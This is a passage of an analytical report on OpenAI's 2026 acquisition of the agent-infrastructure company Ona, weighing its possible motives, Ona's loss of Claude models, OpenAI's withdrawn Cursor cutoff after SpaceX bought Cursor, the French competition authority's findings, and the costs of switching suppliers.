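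### Other reasons to buy Ona

#### Customers wanted control

OpenAI said it bought Ona because organisations need control over their agents. A company that had fallen behind would prefer this explanation to admitting it was behind, but the explanation has independent support. *The 2026 Gartner Magic Quadrant for Enterprise AI Coding Agents* (Vaughan, 2026) outlines Gartner's criteria for such agents, which include data residency (which country the data stays in), role-based permissions, and audit logs.

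Anthropic had heard the same thing from its own customers. According to jc-aiwiki's (2026) notes on Anthropic's May launch event, the company asked developers before launching Managed Agents what was stopping companies from using agents. About half mentioned credentials, security or access, and the other leading obstacle was control over infrastructure. So OpenAI might have bought a company like Ona even if Anthropic had never launched its sandboxes.

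This explanation is consistent with OpenAI trying to catch up. If banks were choosing Claude partly because they didn't trust Codex with their systems, giving the banks more control would be a way to win them back.

#### OpenAI was preparing to sell shares

The Spanish site TIC's en la Web argued in *OpenAI compra Ona* (2026) that the timing was no coincidence. It said investors would ask how OpenAI could make money from agents, and that Ona helped OpenAI present Codex as a platform that large companies would pay for continuously. The article also cited an estimate that OpenAI was spending about $2.20 for every dollar it took in, which would make presenting Codex this way more valuable.

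Ona's sales could hardly have affected OpenAI's accounts. In CIO, Dayaratna put Ona's revenue at about $7 million in 2025 and guessed that it would be $10 million to $15 million in 2026. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, or about $15 million every five hours. Axios called business adoption a key metric for investors, so they might still have cared about the customers Ona could bring to Codex.

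The filing probably affected when and how OpenAI announced the deal more than whether it wanted Ona. OpenAI was already buying companies well before the filing, with eight acquisitions in 2025 by Techzine's count.

#### OpenAI wanted the team

OpenAI could use the experience of Ona's engineers, but wanting to hire them doesn't explain very well why it bought the company. It had hired Peter Steinberger for his experience with personal agents without buying a company. Buying Ona also meant taking on its software and contracts and going through a regulatory review.

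The probable price also suggests that OpenAI wanted more than staff. Dayaratna estimated it at about $450 million to $500 million, or 30 times the highest guess at Ona's revenue. At the same multiple, revenue of $10 million would give a price of $300 million. Across this range, OpenAI would have paid about $4 million to $6 million for each of Ona's 79 employees. AI companies have paid more than that for famous researchers, but it would be a lot for every employee of an infrastructure company. This calculation is speculative because neither company published the price.

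#### OpenAI wanted customers to stay

The cheap switching Kharazian described helped OpenAI when it was offering companies free months to leave a rival. Once those companies had moved to Codex, it became a risk, because they could leave just as easily. A company that has set up machines, credentials and rules around Codex has more to redo if it changes supplier. TIC's en la Web thought the main purpose of the deal was to make leaving harder, and predicted that leaving would become more expensive as customers adapted their environments to Codex.

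Andersen also pointed to competition from traditional software and cloud companies, particularly Microsoft, which were building the tools around the popular models. Without a stronger product for large companies' programmers, he said, OpenAI and Anthropic would each be "just another model that could be easily replaced". Techzine also mentioned Google's and Microsoft's agent platforms as alternatives that OpenAI's customers might otherwise have chosen. If this is right, OpenAI would have had a reason to buy Ona even if Codex had been ahead of Claude Code.

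### What would tell the readings apart

OpenAI could have had all of these motives at once. The explanations conflict only over which motive was the main one, and each answer leads to different expectations.

| Main reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up with Anthropic | Internal records link the purchase to sales lost to Claude | OpenAI planned it while winning most of those sales |
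| Customers' demand for control | Shared customers asked OpenAI for it before the talks | Few companies use it once it works with Codex |
| The share sale | OpenAI promotes the deal to investors but does little with the product | OpenAI keeps investing in Ona whether or not it lists |
| The team | OpenAI closes the product and gives the engineers other work | OpenAI keeps developing and selling the product |
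| Keeping customers on Codex | OpenAI removes rival models or makes it harder to leave | Customers can still use rival models on equal terms |

Catching up with Claude and meeting customers' demands are the hardest motives to tell apart, because a lost sale could be evidence for both. OpenAI's sales records might settle the question. If banks had rejected Codex because they couldn't run it in their own cloud and then chosen Claude, both explanations would be right. If those banks had instead bought no agent at all, OpenAI would have had good reason to buy Ona even without a rival.

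## Does the race limit which models and tools customers can choose?

In 2026 some customers lost access to models they wanted, mainly because model makers were reluctant to supply a tool that a rival had bought. Ona's customers could no longer use Claude in Ona's own agent, and for about three months OpenAI refused to supply new models to the code editor Cursor. There is less evidence for the common fear that a company such as OpenAI will trap customers by owning everything their agents depend on.

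### How Ona's agent lost Claude

Before the sale closed, Ona's large customers could choose between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In July, Ona's settings offered five ways to connect a model, three of which gave access to Claude: a key from Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. The Bedrock connection was at least ten months old by then. According to Ona's *AWS Bedrock*, customers could use Claude Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 from a runner in their own AWS account, even if the runner had no internet access.

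Shortly before the sale closed on 10 August, Ona told customers that Anthropic was ending its access to Claude because of the OpenAI deal. In the same message, Ona withdrew its Claude-based agent from Ona Cloud, moved customers' Automations there to OpenAI's models, and apologised for the short notice. Anthropic doesn't appear to have given its own account.

Ona treated customers differently if they used Claude with their own keys. It wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to disable their access, but that Ona was "not confident that will remain the case". It strongly recommended that they move to the Codex harness and offered to help.

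By November, Ona required customers with a runner on AWS or Google's cloud to use OpenAI's models. It had replaced its instructions for connecting Claude through Anthropic or Vertex with instructions for OpenAI's models. Customers could still use Bedrock, but only for OpenAI's models. Ona still made exceptions for large customers that needed their own provider, though the guides it gave them also covered only OpenAI's models.

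If OpenAI had bought Ona mainly to keep customers on Codex, it would probably remove rival models. Claude is no longer available in Ona, but Ona says Anthropic first ended the access that Ona paid for. Ona or OpenAI probably then dropped the connections that customers paid for themselves, unless Anthropic asked for that after the notice.

Customers may still be able to run Claude Code in an Ona environment, since Ona's notice listed it as a harness they could use there. The retailer's engineers could start it by hand and sign in with the company's Anthropic account. But they probably couldn't use Ona's Automations to run it on all 50 repositories, so they would have to write their own program to do that.

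Ona doesn't appear to have announced an end date for its product, and by November it had added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so someone is still developing it. New customers probably have to speak to a salesperson first, since by October the menu above Landgraf's letter only had options to sign in or contact sales.

### What makes leaving expensive

A company that owns the model, the harness and the environment can make it hard for customers to leave without forbidding it, because customers accumulate settings adapted to each part. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that if a team's prompts, project rules, memory and workflows work only with one model provider on one platform, other companies control the most vulnerable parts of its setup.

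The table gives estimates of what the retailer would face if it moved from Ona to Anthropic's self-hosted environments for Claude Code. They are based on how the two products work, not on a real migration.

| What the retailer has | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| Code and tests | Nothing, because they are in its repositories |
| `devcontainer.json` files | Build a software image for Anthropic's runners from them |
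| Instructions and skills for the agent | Convert some text files, which an agent can help with |
| Automations and `automations.yaml` | Rewrite them, because Ona designed the format |
| Saved secrets | Enter them again in a new store |
| Rules for temporary credentials | Rewrite them, because they rely on tokens that Ona signs |
| Audit logs | Export the old ones and connect the new ones to its security monitoring |
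| Approval from the security team | Apply again for the new product |

The first three rows contain most of what the retailer's engineers have written, and it moves easily. `devcontainer.json` is an open format that several other tools can read. The items in the later rows cost more to move, and that cost grows with the number of systems an agent can reach. A programmer with two subscriptions needs only the first few rows, while a bank needs them all, which may explain why Kharazian said that switching cost very little and TIC's en la Web expected it to become harder.

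Buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic makes it easier to switch later. If a customer already has a contract with Anthropic, its lawyers have read the terms and its security team knows the supplier. A team that uses Claude for a few repositories also learns which instructions need changing before it has to move the rest.

Customers can separate the model from the harness more easily than the companies' own products suggest. A free program, llmman's *Run any agent on any model*, can start Claude Code or Codex with a model from another provider or one on the user's own computer. In its main example, Claude Code runs on Qwen, a Chinese model. The new combination may perform worse, because OpenAI and Anthropic each develop their harness alongside their own models. Customers would also still have to deal with the credentials and approvals in the table.

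### What the French competition authority found

France's competition authority studied AI agents during the first half of 2026. It opened the inquiry, initially about chatbots, on its own initiative in January and invited public comments. It heard from OpenAI, Google, the online shop Cdiscount, the broadcaster TF1 and others, and held a formal session on 10 June, the day before OpenAI announced the Ona deal. It also ran an experiment with two AI agents to see how they chose sources when recommending products.

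The result, the Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), is advisory, so it doesn't oblige any company to change its behaviour. It put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026. Its summary doesn't specify whether this is a share of users, visits or revenue, and these measures can differ widely, as they do for Codex and Claude Code. The sector also includes general chatbots, so the figure doesn't measure the companies' share of the market for coding agents.

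The authority was concerned about companies that build agents into products people already use, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Office, Google's Gemini in Android and Meta AI in WhatsApp. A competitor without such a product has to spend more to reach the same people. The authority noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had become important without controlling the whole chain. OpenAI has since become more like the integrated companies by putting Codex in the ChatGPT app and buying Ona.

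The authority found that individuals and businesses often use several agents, which limits lock-in, but it also found major technical obstacles to moving data between them. An agent that keeps a long history can give more personal answers, but that history also makes the agent harder to leave. The authority asked companies to let users switch without losing much information or functionality. For Ona's customers, copying conversations would be only a small part of switching, because most of the work involves credentials and rules.

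The authority also found that companies building an agent on another company's model depend on that supplier, especially when they reach the model through an API, a connection to the supplier's servers. Ona was in this position with Claude. Downloading an open-weight model reduces the dependence because the supplier can't switch off a copy the customer already has.

The summary recommends vigilance only about deals in which large digital companies buy stakes in competing agent makers or partner with them. Ona had its own agent, so the purchase might narrowly fit that description, but OpenAI wanted Ona for its infrastructure.

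The authority also recommends that the European Commission consider regulating online marketplaces for models, a category that would include Bedrock, under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest platforms. The aim is to give model makers fair access. Such a rule might stop Amazon from hiding Claude or GPT-6 in its catalogue, but it wouldn't make Anthropic supply its models to a tool that OpenAI owns.

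### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor, an editor that lets programmers choose models from several companies, also depended on outside suppliers, and a rival bought it in August. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, completed the purchase on 14 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, put the price at $60 billion, all in shares. Cursor and Musk's AI business had already released the Grok 4.5 model together in July.

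Two weeks after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed shutting off existing models on 12 November and said that Cursor would not get future models, including Astra. OpenAI could cancel only within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. That period probably ended on the proposed date, which was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed.

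OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, citing two of Musk's other companies. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

The shut-off would have affected people who used OpenAI's models through their Cursor plan. They could have kept using the models with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), but would have paid OpenAI's standard prices. Popular AI added that several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies. Programmers could also install OpenAI's Codex extension in Cursor. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cannot use GPT 5.6 extension on cursor IDE* explains that the models available in the extension depend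 on the user's ChatGPT account and that Cursor can't change them.

OpenAI never carried out the shut-off. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, then announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. SpaceX had renamed the editor Grok Build two days earlier and kept other companies' models in it, according to 李 (2026) in *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，将 AI 模型接入 Grok Build*. The editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family.

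But OpenAI seems to have withheld its new models from Cursor for about three months, between the notice on 28 August and the agreement on 2 December. During that time, people who relied on their Cursor plan still had GPT-5.6, which Cursor had added in July, as well as Claude and other models.

IDC argued that OpenAI's decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. The December agreement fits OpenAI's own explanation better than IDC's. It includes stronger protections around how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output, and OpenAI would have had little reason to give Cursor access to Astra if it mainly wanted to weaken Cursor. Money may also have mattered, since OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months and Cursor had been a customer for nearly four years.

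Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, by contrast, said within hours of OpenAI's notice that his company planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic had a partnership with SpaceX, while OpenAI had spent much of the year in court with Musk. Anthropic was thus willing to supply one competitor's tool weeks after it had reportedly stopped supplying one that another competitor was about to buy. Customers therefore can't use a general rule to predict which tools will keep which models.

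European law gives little protection to customers whose provider withdraws, as happened to Ona's Claude users. In August, Constantin pointed out that the EU's rules on switching cloud services only protect customers who choose to leave a provider.

### Tools that still offer several models

Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot and makes its own models, but Copilot still offers models from Microsoft's competitors. When GitHub (2026) announced at the end of July that it would retire several older models, it suggested replacements from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But the owner of a tool can shorten its list of models at any time. According to GitHub's *Updates to available models in Copilot on web* (2026), the company removed every Gemini model from Copilot's web chat in May, saying that a shorter list would make the answers more reliable.

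Amazon sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Bedrock. Its head of partnerships, Ruba Borno, said in October that Bedrock had more than a hundred models and that customers chose different ones for different work (Haranas (2026), in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). Amazon earns money whichever model customers pick, so it has good reason to keep offering both. But Ona's customers found that having a model on Bedrock doesn't help if their tool no longer connects to it.

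### What is still a prediction

No company appears to have said publicly that it tried to leave Ona or Codex and found leaving too expensive. This is only weak evidence that leaving is easy, because OpenAI has owned Ona for less than four months and large companies often sign contracts for a year or more. The first real test will come when those contracts come up for renewal.

IDC expected models and harnesses to become more closely tied. Ona has moved in that direction since the summer, while Cursor has so far avoided it. Ona had promised that its commitment to choice would not change, and wrote that tools should win on quality, "not because customers are locked in or competitors are locked out". Its requirement that runners use OpenAI's models is hard to reconcile with that promise, even if Anthropic started the change.

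A bank that leaves Ona to get Claude back could move to Anthropic's self-hosted environments, which run Claude Code, but it would again depend on one company for its agent and its models. To use OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on the same machines, it could rent sandboxes from one of the seven providers that both companies list. It would then have to build much of what it bought from Ona, including the permissions and audit logs.
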